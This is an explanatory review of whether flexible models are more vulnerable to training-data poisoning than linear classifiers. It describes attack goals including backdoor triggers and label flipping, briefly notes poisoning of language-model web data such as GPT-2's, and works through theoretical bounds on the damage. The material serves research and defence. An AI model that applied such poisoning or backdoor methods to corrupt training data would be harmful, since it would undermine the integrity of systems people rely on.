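# Are Higher-Capacity Models More Vulnerable to Data Poisoning than Linear Models?

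## Data poisoning, model capacity and linear separability

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them serves the attacker's goal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Models have become more exposed since then because developers now gather training data from sources they do not control. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages linked from Reddit. Anyone with a few Reddit accounts could have placed text in that training set.

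A linear classifier divides its inputs with one straight boundary, whereas a neural network or a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) can bend the boundary around small clusters of examples. Either kind of model could plausibly be easier to poison. A flexible model can learn whatever false pattern the attacker plants, but a linear model cannot fit a few odd points separately, so those points may shift its whole boundary. Measured rankings differ between studies, partly because researchers give the attacker different goals and limits and score the damage differently.

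### How an attack proceeds

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) models poisoning as a game between a defender, who wants a classifier with low test error, and an attacker, who wants that error to be high. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the game starts with a clean training set. The attacker then builds a set of poisoned points and adds it, and the victim trains on both sets. The model's error is measured on fresh clean data from the same source as the clean training set, so mistakes on the poisoned points do not count.

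The attacker is limited by the poisoning ratio and the constraint set. The poisoning ratio is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so at a ratio of 3%, the attacker can add 30 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The constraint set is the set of points the attacker may insert. For images, it might contain every picture whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For a set of spam e-mails, Suya and colleagues let the attacker give each feature any value between its minimum and maximum in the real data. A defence that removes unusual points before training shrinks the constraint set further.

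Researchers use "poisoning ratio" for different quantities. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, alter existing examples and report the altered share of the whole training set. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, count only examples in the subgroup under attack and divide the number poisoned by the number clean. If an attacker flips 200 labels in a subgroup of 300 examples, within a training set of 30,000, the ratio is less than 1% by the first definition and 2 by the second, since 100 examples in the subgroup remain clean.

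Attackers also differ in what they know. Koh and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set, because they think a defender should withstand the best-informed opponent. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' work knows neither the victim's training examples nor its parameters, and uses a separate sample of similar data. Results against the better-informed attacker are closer to a worst case.

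### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on all test data. NIST calls this "availability poisoning" and cites an early attack on spam filters. The attackers wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail as well, which made it useless to its owner, as the attackers intended.

A targeted attack aims at one or a few known inputs. For example, an attacker might want a malware detector to pass one particular file and not care what it does with any other.

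A subpopulation attack falls between these two. The attacker wants the model to make errors throughout one subgroup, including on members the attacker has never seen, and to behave normally everywhere else. Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced the idea, inserted 126 points into the training data for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting model misclassified 74% of one subgroup and was about as accurate as before on other images.

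In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Khan and Abusaqer added a white three-by-three-pixel square to the bottom-right corner of some training images of handwritten digits and relabelled those images as zeros. A model trained on them learns to classify any digit with the square as a zero. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) treats the images with triggers as an artificial subpopulation. In practice, a backdoor attacker must be able to add the trigger to the input at the moment of use, whereas an ordinary subpopulation attack works on members of a natural subgroup without altering them.

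Jagielski and colleagues describe all four goals using two data distributions, one on which the attacker wants errors and one on which the attacker wants the model to stay accurate. For an indiscriminate attack, the first distribution covers all the data and the second is empty. For a backdoor, the second covers all normal data, and the first is the same data with the trigger added. This scheme helps in comparing models because extra flexibility plausibly matters more when the attacker has to change behaviour on some inputs and preserve it on others.

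### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier represents each input as a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and looks only at the sign of the total:

prediction = sign(w·x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, and the two classes are labeled +1 and −1. The boundary is a straight line when there are two input numbers, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, when there are more.

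Training does not minimise the number of mistakes directly, because that is hard to compute. It minimises a loss, a penalty for each example that is easier to work with. Much of the poisoning literature uses the hinge loss, which for an example with label y is

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}

An example with label +1 and a score of 2 has a hinge loss of 0. An example exactly on the boundary, with a score of 0, has a loss of 1. One on the wrong side with a score of −30 has a loss of 31, as much as 31 examples on the boundary. A single remote point can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, and minimising the total loss may mean accepting errors on some of them to reduce the loss on that point. The constraint set matters so much to a linear model because it limits how remote a poisoned point can be. Suya and colleagues measure the size of the set as the gap between the largest and smallest values of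 w·x among permitted points. For images with pixels between 0 and 1, that gap equals the sum of the absolute weights.

Most training procedures use regularization, which adds a term, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss to penalise large weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A linear classifier trained with hinge loss and this penalty is a linear support vector machine, or linear SVM. Logistic regression, the other common linear model, also has a linear boundary but uses a smoother loss.

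### Three senses of capacity

A model's capacity is the complexity of the patterns it can fit. Researchers vary capacity in different ways, which may not have the same effect on vulnerability to poisoning.

The most familiar way to increase a model's capacity is to allow a curved boundary. If one class forms a cluster and the other a ring around it, no straight line can separate them, but a small neural network can. Comparing logistic regression with a random forest varies capacity in this sense, but it also varies the whole training method, so a difference in how much poisoning damages the two models need not come from the shape of the boundary.

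Adding parameters or input dimensions can also increase capacity. Gupta and colleagues use parameter count to compare small and large versions of the same kind of non-linear neural network. A linear model's capacity grows with its number of inputs. In two dimensions, a straight line can produce any labelling of three points that do not lie on one line. More generally, a linear classifier with n input numbers can reproduce any labelling of n + 1 points in general position. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input numbers, so a linear classifier could fit even random labels on 785 suitable images. A linear model can therefore have high capacity, and may have more than it needs when a problem has few examples and many features.

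The third way to raise capacity is to weaken regularization, which gives the weights more freedom without changing the form of the boundary or the number of parameters. Although strong regularization reduces the pull of any single example, Koh and colleagues warn that it can make a model more susceptible to attack because the model is less able to fit a small fraction of poisoned points. Their warning concerns linear classifiers under indiscriminate attack, where a less regularized model may be able to fit the poisoned points and still fit the clean ones. It does not necessarily apply to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to fit the poisoned examples.

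### Exact separability and class separation

A dataset is exactly linearly separable if some hyperplane puts every training example on the correct side. This does not guarantee that a linear classifier is safe from poisoning, because the distance between the hyperplane and the nearest examples can still be very small.

Suya and colleagues measure class separation by projecting every example onto the classifier's weight vector, which reduces it to the single number w·x. They then divide the distance between the two class means (Sep) by the typical spread within the classes (SD). The division makes the measure comparable across datasets, because doubling all the weights doubles both quantities but leaves the predictions unchanged.

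A dataset can be exactly linearly separable and still have a low Sep/SD. Suppose 99 blue points lie 1 mm to the right of zero on a line and one more lies 1,001 mm to the right, with 100 red points mirroring them on the left. A boundary at zero classifies all 200 points correctly. The class means are at +11 mm and −11 mm, 22 mm apart, but the two distant points raise the standard deviation within each class to about 99.5 mm, so Sep/SD is only 0.22. Moving the boundary 2 mm to the right misclassifies 99 blue points and raises the error from 0 to 49.5%.

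On a second ruler, half the blue points sit at 45 mm and half at 55 mm, and the red points again mirror them. This set is also exactly separable, but the means are 100 mm apart and the spread is 5 mm, so Sep/SD is 20. Shifting the boundary by the same 2 mm misclassifies no points. This example does not show how much poison it takes to move the boundary. On that question, theory shows that class separation can protect linear models.

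High class separation does not require exact separability either. With 1,000 points per class on the second ruler, mislabelling one red point as blue makes a perfect boundary impossible but only lowers Sep/SD from 20 to about 18.

Real data show a similar gap. On handwritten sixes and nines from MNIST, Suya and colleagues' linear SVM had a clean test error of 0.3% and a Sep/SD of 6.92. On the Enron spam collection, after they had removed messages near the boundary (3% of the total), the clean error was 0.2% and Sep/SD was 1.18. Test error is only a rough guide to whether the training data are exactly separable, but the two tasks look equally easy when judged by clean accuracy.

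Papers on this topic do not use terms uniformly. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) use "class separation" for a setting in a program that generates synthetic data. The setting controls the distance between the class centres, without dividing that distance by the spread.

### Measures of damage

For indiscriminate attacks, the usual measure is the error increase, which is test error after poisoning minus test error before it, in percentage points. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if the error increase exceeds the poisoning ratio, so an attack with 3% poison must raise test error by more than three points. Someone choosing which model to deploy may care more about the final error. A third measure is the ratio of final to initial error, which Suya and colleagues think might matter more in security-critical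 uses, though they do not pursue it. For example, a fraud detector whose error rises from 0.1% to 1% makes ten times as many mistakes, even though the increase is less than one point.

These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose that poisoning takes model A from 2% to 8% error and model B from 10% to 14%. A has the larger error increase and B the higher final error. Khan and Abusaqer's results contain a real instance, from an experiment in which they gave random wrong labels to 20% of their MNIST training images:

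| Model | Error before | Error after | Error increase (points) | Final/initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 2% | 8% | 6 | 4.0 |
| B (invented) | 10% | 14% | 4 | 1.4 |
| Logistic regression | 9.95% | 17.00% | 7.05 | 1.7 |
| Linear SVM | 16.00% | 20.95% | 4.95 | 1.3 |

Logistic regression's error rose more, but it was still the more accurate model afterwards. These figures come from one random seed and 2,000 test images, so they are weak evidence about which of the two models is generally more fragile. The difference between ranking models by error increase and by final accuracy matters for any comparison across capacities. A flexible model often starts with a lower error, so it has more accuracy to lose, and its error can rise more while it remains the better classifier.

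Attacks on a subgroup of the data need their own measures. Researchers consider target damage, the loss of accuracy on the attacked subgroup, together with collateral damage, the loss of accuracy everywhere else. Rose and colleagues instead record the smallest poisoning ratio that makes the model misclassify at least half the subgroup. A model that resists small amounts of poisoned data but then loses accuracy abruptly can do well on either target damage or the smallest poisoning ratio and badly on the other.

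Khan and Abusaqer measure the backdoor success rate by adding the trigger to test images from outside the target class and calculating the share that the model assigns to that class. Ordinary test error barely reflects this rate. When they added their white square to 5% of the MNIST training images, logistic regression's accuracy on clean images went from 90.05% to 90.10%, but the model classified 98.6% of the images with the square as zeros.

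## Why accurate non-linear models may attract attackers

Attackers may prefer a model that is harder to poison if corrupting it is worth more to them. On this view, accurate non-linear models are the natural targets. They make fewer mistakes than linear models on many tasks, so organisations use them for important decisions, and an attacker who corrupts one does more harm or earns more money.

Authors usually discuss attackers' incentives but leave implicit the argument that accurate non-linear models may attract attackers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) begins with the claim that the wide adoption of machine learning and deep learning in critical applications gives adversaries "strong incentives" to manipulate the results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, come closer to the full argument when they call generative AI systems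 "high-value targets for adversarial manipulation". They expect the possible harm to grow as these systems become able to open files, retrieve credentials and carry out financial operations. This reasoning ties a system's value to attackers more to its permissions than to its accuracy, so a simple linear model that could release payments would also be worth attacking.

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) comes closest to making this argument for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as loan records. It describes decision trees as among the most effective models for such data and says that poisoning research has largely neglected them. This is a good reason to study attacks on trees, but it does not show that attackers prefer them.

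None of these papers says that non-linear models give attackers a stronger incentive than linear ones. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) also mentions "strong incentives", but it studies attacks on linear regression, using data from health care, loan assessment and real estate. The incentive seems to come from the importance of the decision, whichever kind of model makes it.

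### Popularity, accuracy to lose and ease of poisoning

The claim that non-linear models are more at risk can mean that attackers meet them more often because more organisations use them, that they have more accuracy to lose, or that the same poisoned data changes their behaviour more. The first two affect what an attacker stands to gain, but only the third is a matter of vulnerability. A model can be popular without being vulnerable in this sense. For example, *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) describes random forests as one of the most popular algorithms for tabular data and as more robust, in some cases, than other models, including neural networks.

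A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose, but the difference can be small. On the full MNIST task, with all ten digits, Suya and colleagues report a clean test error of 7.4% for a linear SVM and 0.8% for a small neural network. An attack that reduced both models to random guessing, which has 90% error, would add 82.6 points to the linear model's error and 89.2 points to the network's, only 8% more. The difference is larger when the linear model is inaccurate before the attack. Suppose that on a two-class task a linear model has 30% error and a non-linear one 5%. Reducing both to random guessing, which here has 50% error, would add 20 points to the linear model's error and 45 to the non-linear model's. These figures are upper limits on the damage, and an attack with a small poisoning ratio may do much less.

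### Where linear models are still used

The argument assumes that non-linear models are more accurate. This assumption is weakest where the data are nearly separable, because a linear model already makes few errors. Suya and colleagues' linear SVM had a clean error of 1.2% on handwritten ones and sevens, 0.8% on Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) and 2.9% on the unfiltered Enron spam collection, so even a perfect non-linear model could improve accuracy by less than three percentage points on any of them. In the two-dimensional synthetic data of *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, linear models became more accurate as the classes moved apart and the labels became less noisy, which leaves less room for a non-linear model to improve on them. On the Adult data, census records that researchers use to predict income, the linear SVM's error was 21.5%, so a non-linear model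 may improve accuracy more, although some of that error may come from noise that no model can remove.

A small gain in accuracy can still matter to a large operator. If a mail provider handles 100 million messages a day, cutting its spam filter's error from 2.9% to 1.9% prevents a million mistakes a day. The provider might well adopt a neural network for that gain, and the filter would be an attractive target because so many people rely on it. So near-separability weakens the argument for most operators but doesn't remove it for the largest ones.

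Extra flexibility also brings no gain on some important tasks. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, trained seven models to predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A wrong dose could kill the patient, because too much causes bleeding and too little fails to prevent clots. Before poisoning, the four linear models had mean absolute errors between 8.40 and 8.52, while the three non-linear models had errors of 8.41, 10.05 (the neural network) and 10.85. A hospital choosing by accuracy would have no reason to prefer a non-linear model for this task.

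Accuracy is not the only reason to choose a model either. Suya and colleagues point out that linear models are simple and that people can interpret their predictions. They list several security-critical uses in which linear models remain competitive:

- malware detection;
- recommendation systems;
- training with differential privacy, a method that limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one person's data.

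Android malware detection allows a direct comparison between linear and non-linear models. Drebin, a well-known detector, represents an app as a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, and classifies it with a linear model. DeepDrebin uses the same features but replaces the linear model with a three-layer neural network. *LAMD* (2025) uses both as baselines and counts both as current state of the art. This is evidence of what researchers consider competitive, but only weak evidence of which detectors companies run.

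Some systems combine the two kinds of model. According to Suya and colleagues, Amazon's SageMaker, a commercial service for training models, handles images by training a linear model on top of a pretrained feature extractor, a network already trained to turn a picture into a list of useful numbers. The complete system is non-linear and may be very accurate, but if the customer trains only the last layer, an attacker who poisons the customer's data is attacking a linear learner. Suya (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Poisoning Attacks?*, reports preliminary experiments in which a deeper network, trained for long enough, produced features that made the linear classifier on top harder to poison. A more capable non-linear component can therefore protect the linear one, at least if the attacker cannot also poison the feature extractor's training data.

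### An attacker's expected payoff

A rough way to put the incentive and the vulnerability together is to multiply three quantities:

expected payoff = reach × damage × chance of success

Reach is the number of decisions the model makes, and damage is the extra share of those decisions it gets wrong after a successful attack. In an invented example, a linear malware detector checks 1 million files a month and a non-linear one checks 10 million. A successful attack makes either detector misclassify an extra 20% of files. The attack works half the time against the linear detector but only one time in ten against the non-linear one.

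| | Linear detector | Non-linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| Files checked per month | 1 million | 10 million |
| Extra errors if the attack succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of success | 50% | 10% |
| Expected extra errors per month | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The non-linear detector offers the attacker twice the expected payoff, although an attack on it is five times less likely to succeed. The attacker prefers it in the table only because it has greater reach. If both detectors checked 1 million files, the expected payoff from the non-linear one would fall to 20,000 and the attacker would prefer the linear one. Someone deciding which model to install in a given product should ignore reach, since the product will have the same number of users either way.

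The lower chance of success against the non-linear detector is plausible. Suya writes that indiscriminate attacks on large neural networks "remain challenging". Later sections compare the measured damage. An attacker with a different goal, such as planting a backdoor, could be more likely to succeed against the non-linear detector than against the linear one.

The formula leaves out the attacker's costs, which also depend on the model. A straightforward attack on a decision tree tries flipping each training label, retrains the tree each time, keeps the most harmful flip and repeats. Calzavara and colleagues calculate that this could mean building 2.5 million trees for 5,000 training examples and 500 flips. Their own attack is faster because it retrains only the part of the tree that a flip affects. Poisoning a linear model takes less computation. *The Hammer and the Nut* presents a heuristic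 that avoids the usual computationally intensive optimisation. Still, computing time is probably a minor expense for an attacker with a lot to gain.

A more serious limitation is that many attackers cannot choose their victim. A fraudster who wants a loan from a particular bank has to attack whatever model that bank uses. Attackers also don't always know what kind of model they are attacking. Müller and colleagues designed their attack for someone who knows nothing about the model and has only a smaller substitute for the training data. Such an attacker can favour non-linear models only by guessing that an important system probably uses one.

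### Getting poisoned data into the training set

An attacker's access to the training data depends mainly on how the developer collects it. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a mailbox and marks spam as legitimate mail to mislead a filter that learns from users' reports. Another attacker might give selected products low ratings to manipulate a recommender system. Neither attacker needs to break into anything, and both methods would work whether the developer trains a linear model or a neural network.

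When people assemble a dataset by hand, each contributor controls a share of it. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who each supplied about 1.7% of it on average. Müller and colleagues therefore regard 2% poison as an amount that a single dishonest contributor could supply. In their experiment, that amount raised the median error of the seven models from 8.49 to 11.07 and reduced the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20% of the correct one) by about 21%.

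Müller and colleagues note that data gathered automatically from the web, like GPT-2's training text, are easier to reach. But poisoning a fixed share of a web-scale dataset takes far more material. Two per cent of 10,000 records is 200, whereas 2% of a billion web pages is 20 million. A larger dataset therefore makes an attack harder if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it. That protection largely disappears if the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, as some of the experiments on language models of different sizes suggest for certain backdoors.

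### Industry surveys and incident reports

Surveys show that companies worry about poisoning. In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), ten of 28 organisations named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, while two named adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model. The researchers suggest that this may be due to the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abusive messages in 2016 after users fed it offensive material. One respondent mentioned Tay by name. Still, only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

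*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports that practitioners had encountered poisoning in practice, including incidents that never reached the media. Participants who said they already knew about attacks on machine learning were also more concerned about them, so answers about which threat is worst may partly reflect what respondents have read. These answers are weak evidence about which models are vulnerable, although they are useful for learning what companies fear.

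Poisoning is hard to find in incident records, which ought to be firmer evidence. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a ranking of security risks in applications built on large language models with 6,639 labelled incidents from public databases. The ranking comes from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Three language models sorted the incidents into categories, and a human reviewer checked 1,200 of them. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate what proportion of the true cases of data and model poisoning the sorting had found, so they ranked poisoning solely by expert vote, using a survey of about 29 practitioners. Even a raw count of incidents would be unreliable, because the sorting confused poisoning with weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as lists of numbers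 for searching. Only 13% of the incidents labelled as vector weaknesses belonged in that category.

This corpus could not have settled the comparison with linear models, because its categories describe weaknesses in language-model software. A poisoned linear spam filter, for example, would fall outside them.

Even a complete list of incidents would not by itself show which models are more vulnerable. Suppose 10,000 systems are in use, of which 9,500 are neural networks and 500 are linear models, and the list contains 90 poisoning incidents involving neural networks and 10 involving linear models. Neural networks account for most of the incidents, but attackers have hit only about 0.9% of them, compared with 2% of the linear models. Those rates still combine how often attackers try with how often they succeed. Separating the two would require counting failed attempts, and attempts that do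 no noticeable damage are the least likely to reach a public database.

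## Theory: when class separation protects a linear classifier

An attack on a linear classifier can fail because the data protect the classifier or because the attack was weak. Trying more attacks cannot settle which, so Suya and colleagues worked out the most damage that any indiscriminate attack could do. They calculated this maximum exactly for a simple model with one input number and derived an upper limit on it for linear classifiers in general. In both results, well-separated classes help protect the classifier, but only if the attacker is also limited in how far from the clean data they can place poisoned points.

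### The optimal attack

An attack is optimal if no other permitted set of poisoned points leads to a higher error on clean data. The attacker has a poisoning ratio ε and a constraint set C, knows the clean data and the training procedure, and solves this problem:

choose the poisoned set S to maximise the error of h, with S inside C and |S| ≤ ε × (number of clean examples)

Here h is the model that minimises the total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. To remove the luck of a particular sample, Suya and colleagues also define the attack for probability distributions. The learner then minimises

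L(h; clean) + ε·L(h; poison)

where L is the average loss. They prove that the two versions give nearly the same error when there is enough training data. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single minimum, and that the error changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Regularized linear models usually meet these conditions. The one-input model has no regularization, so the proof does not automatically cover it.

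A larger budget never hurts an optimal attacker. If the best attack uses only 2% poison and the limit is 3%, the attacker can fill the remaining 1% with clean and poisoned data in the proportions already present. The composition of the training data stays the same, so the learner arrives at the same model. A real attack that does less damage with a larger budget is therefore not optimal.

### A model with one input

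In the one-input model, half the examples have the label −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −m, and the other half have the label +1 and follow one with mean m. Both distributions have standard deviation σ. (Suya and colleagues also allow means that are not symmetric about zero, which makes the formulas longer.) The attacker may place points anywhere between −u and u with either label.

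The learner minimises hinge loss, but its weight can only be +1 or −1. With a weight of +1, it predicts the positive class to the right of the boundary, which is correct for these data, and with −1 it predicts the positive class to the left. The attacker can therefore do harm by moving the boundary or by reversing the classifier's direction. Moving the boundary can raise the error to at most 50%, when the model gives every example the same label, but reversing the direction can raise it much further.

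The attacker needs only two locations for the poison, because distance affects the size of the hinge loss but not its slope. Suppose the boundary is at zero and the attacker adds a point at −3 with the label +1. Its loss is 4, and moving the boundary one unit to the left would reduce that loss by 1. A point at −90 with the same label has a loss of 91, but the same move would also reduce it by 1. Both points therefore have the same influence on the boundary's final position.

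The attacker can use this to improve any set of poisoned points:

- Move every point that pulls the boundary left to −u, with the label +1.
- Move every point that pulls it right to u, with the label −1.
- Divide any points that have no influence equally between these two locations.

The boundary stays where it was, but a classifier with weight +1 now has the highest possible loss on the poisoned points, while one with weight −1 labels them all correctly with no loss. No other arrangement of the poison favors reversing the classifier's direction more strongly, so the attacker only has to decide how to split the poison between the two ends.

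### The weight-flipping condition

The learner reverses direction when the loss it saves on the poisoned points is at least as large as the loss it adds on the clean ones. For symmetric classes, the condition is

ε(1 + u) ≥ f(1 + m) − f(1 − m)

where

f(t) = t·Φ(t/σ) + (σ/√(2π))·exp(−t²/(2σ²))

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The average clean loss is f(1 − m) for the correct direction and f(1 + m) for the reversed one. Each poisoned point costs 1 + u under the correct direction and nothing under the reversed one. For classes that are not symmetric about zero, Suya and colleagues check three ways of dividing the poison between the two ends, because the attacker may not have enough poison to use the most costly division.

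Their Theorem 5.3 then gives the error after an optimal attack. If the condition holds, the direction flips and the error is

Φ(m/σ)

which is 100% minus the clean error. If it does not hold, the attacker puts all the poison at one end and shifts the boundary by a distance s. The error is then

½Φ((s − m)/σ) + ½Φ((−s − m)/σ)

The distance s is the value of b that solves

½Φ((b − m + 1)/σ) − ½Φ((−b − m + 1)/σ) = ε

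The limit u does not appear in this equation. If the attacker cannot reverse the classifier, placing the poison further away does not move the boundary any further.

### A worked example

We calculated the figures in this example from the theorem's formulas, and they do not appear in the paper. With 1,000 clean examples, class means of ±2, a standard deviation of 1 and 30 poisoned points (3% of the clean count), the clean error is 2.28%. Without a flip, the best attack moves the boundary by 0.12 and raises the error to 2.36%.

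To flip the direction, the attacker puts 15 points labelled −1 at u and 15 labelled +1 at −u. The clean examples have a total hinge loss of about 83 under the correct direction and about 3,000 under the reversed one. To make up the difference of 2,917, each of the 30 poison points must have a loss of about 97.2 under the correct direction. This requires u to be at least 96.2, although nearly all the clean data lie between −5 and 5.

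With class means of ±0.5, the clean losses are about 698 and 1,529. The difference is now only about 832, and a flip requires u to be at least 26.7. The table adds a third case, with means of ±5.

| Class means | Clean error | Error without a flip | Smallest u for a flip | Error after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 30.85% | 30.92% | 26.7 | 69.1% |
| ±2 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 96.2 | 97.7% |
| ±5 | 0.00003% | 0.27% | 199 | over 99.99% |

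Separation protects the classifier here mainly by making a flip harder. Suya and colleagues also expect it to reduce the damage when no flip is possible, but in these three cases that damage grows with separation, from 0.06 to 0.08 to 0.27 percentage points. When the classes are far apart, few clean examples lie near the boundary to hold it in place, so it shifts across the gap until it nears one of the classes. The damage remains small, and moving the means even further apart leaves it at about 0.27 points.

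Flipping the classifier, by contrast, does the most harm when the classes are well separated. For such classes, the attacker either gains almost nothing or makes the classifier wrong on nearly every example, depending on where the constraint set allows poison. If the attacker could place poison only between −5 and 5, flipping the classifier for classes with means of ±2 would take 486 poisoned points for every 1,000 clean ones. With means of ±0.5 and poison between −3.5 and 3.5, it would take 185.

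### What the fixed weight hides

A real linear SVM can use any weight, so it can shrink its weight to reduce the loss on remote points. Suya and colleagues leave this case to future work, but a short calculation shows what happens when the attacker divides the poison equally between −u and u. At a weight of zero, every example has a hinge loss of 1. Raising the weight slightly from there reduces the average clean loss at a rate of m and increases the poisoned part of the loss at a rate of εu. The total loss is convex, so the best weight is negative whenever

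εu > m

At 3% poison, a flip then requires only u > 67 for means of ±2 and u > 17 for means of ±0.5. Regularization does not change these thresholds, because its penalty has zero slope at a weight of zero. The fixed weight therefore makes linear models look harder to reverse than they are, although better-separated classes still require more distant poison.

If u has no limit, the attacker can satisfy either version of the condition at any positive poisoning ratio. A single poisoned point can therefore sometimes change an undefended linear model arbitrarily.

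### An upper bound for many inputs

Suya and colleagues have no exact solution for data with many inputs. They instead use Sep, SD and the projected constraint size (Size), which is the width of the constraint set along the weight vector of the model trained on clean data. These correspond to 2m, σ and 2u in the one-input model.

Size can grow with the number of inputs even if each input has the same limits. For images with n pixels between 0 and 1 and a weight vector of length 1, size lies between 1 and √n, so it can reach 28 with 784 pixels.

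Theorem 5.7 combines these quantities into a limit on the damage. For hinge loss without regularization, it becomes

error after the optimal attack ≤ L(clean model; clean data) + ε(1 + Size)

The proof starts from the fact that every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error cannot exceed its average loss on the clean data. Adding its loss on the poison can only increase this bound. The poisoned model minimises the sum of these two losses, so the clean model's sum on the same data is at least as large. The clean model's loss on any permitted point is at most 1 + Size, provided that model's boundary passes through the constraint set.

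Class separation enters the bound through the first term. If the classes are compact and far apart, few clean examples lie near the boundary and the clean loss is low. The bound is therefore smaller when Sep/SD is high and the constraint set is small, as in the one-input model.

However, the bound is loose. With means of ±2, poison between −5 and 5 and a poisoning ratio of 3%, it limits the error to 41%, whereas the exact error from Theorem 5.3 is 2.36%. The bound exceeds 100% once u passes about 15, although the attacker cannot reverse the fixed-weight classifier until u reaches 96. A high bound therefore does not prove that a linear classifier is vulnerable to indiscriminate attacks on that dataset, though a low one does prove that it is safe from them.

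### The min-max bound behind it

The idea comes from earlier work on defences that remove outliers before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that the worst clean loss after poisoning is approximately no greater than

the minimum over models h of [L(h; clean) + ε × the largest loss of h on any permitted point]

In a real attack, the attacker chooses the poison first and the learner then trains on it. In the bound, the learner commits to a model first and the attacker responds with the points that most harm that model. This reversal can only hurt the learner, and it simplifies the calculation because the attacker's best response to a fixed model is to put all the poison on one point.

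Steinhardt and colleagues compute the bound by repeatedly finding the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, then updating the model to reduce the loss on that point and on the clean data. The points they find also form an attack. For convex losses, the gap between the training loss that this attack produces and the upper bound shrinks as the number of points grows.

Theorem 5.7 uses the clean model in this bound rather than the best one, which weakens the bound but shows which properties of the data matter. When Suya and colleagues minimised the bound over models, it was 20.1% for handwritten ones and sevens at 3% poison, while the best attack they ran produced an error of 3.6%.

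The min-max bound assumes that the model's loss on clean training data is close to its loss on new data, and that removing outliers leaves the clean data largely intact. The simple form of the bound also assumes that the attacker cannot influence the constraint set. Steinhardt and colleagues first studied a defence that removes points far from the true class centres, which a real defender would not know. For classifying ones and sevens, they certified that the error could not exceed about 7% even with 30% poison. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with the same amount of poison moved the centres and raised the error to 40%.

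### Guarantees from a margin

The Gaussian model is little help in understanding a real SVM with hundreds of inputs, and the general bound is too loose to explain why such models often withstand poisoning. Other theorems use the margin, the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest clean example. A large margin is a stricter requirement than high class separation, because a single clean example near the boundary makes the margin small but hardly changes the class means.

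*On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) assumes that all examples, including the poisoned ones, lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The clean data have a margin of γ, and the learner caps the length of its weight vector at a value no smaller than 1/γ. The paper also requires that few clean examples be isolated in any direction, a condition it calls "dense pancakes". For any direction, the thin slab perpendicular to it around nearly every clean example must contain at least a fraction ρ of the clean data.

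The proof starts from the assumption that the trained model misclassifies a clean example in a dense slab. The other examples in that slab have almost the same score, so the model either misclassifies them too or leaves them too close to its boundary. All of them have a positive loss, and turning the weights towards the true separator would reduce it. But the model already minimises the total loss, so the same turn must increase the loss on the poisoned points enough to offset that reduction. If there are too few poisoned points to offset it, the model cannot have misclassified the example.

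For hinge loss, the theorem protects every clean example in a dense slab if

poisoning ratio < ρ√(γ² − τ²)

where τ is half the thickness of a slab and can be at most γ/2. With γ = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the model tolerates a ratio of up to 4.3%, wherever in the unit ball the attacker places the points. Cutting γ to 0.01 and τ to 0.005 reduces this to 0.43%. The only errors that remain possible are on isolated examples, and these may be a much smaller share of the data than the poison.

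An attacker who can change labels but not inputs is much weaker. In the worst case, freely chosen poisoned points all lie in the same direction, so their influences on the weights add up. Real examples with flipped labels point in many directions, and in a space with many dimensions their influences largely cancel. Talwar proves that hinge-loss training then tolerates a fraction of flipped labels that stays constant as the number of dimensions d grows, provided the margin exceeds a constant multiple of 1/√d. For 10,000 dimensions, 1/√d is 0.01.

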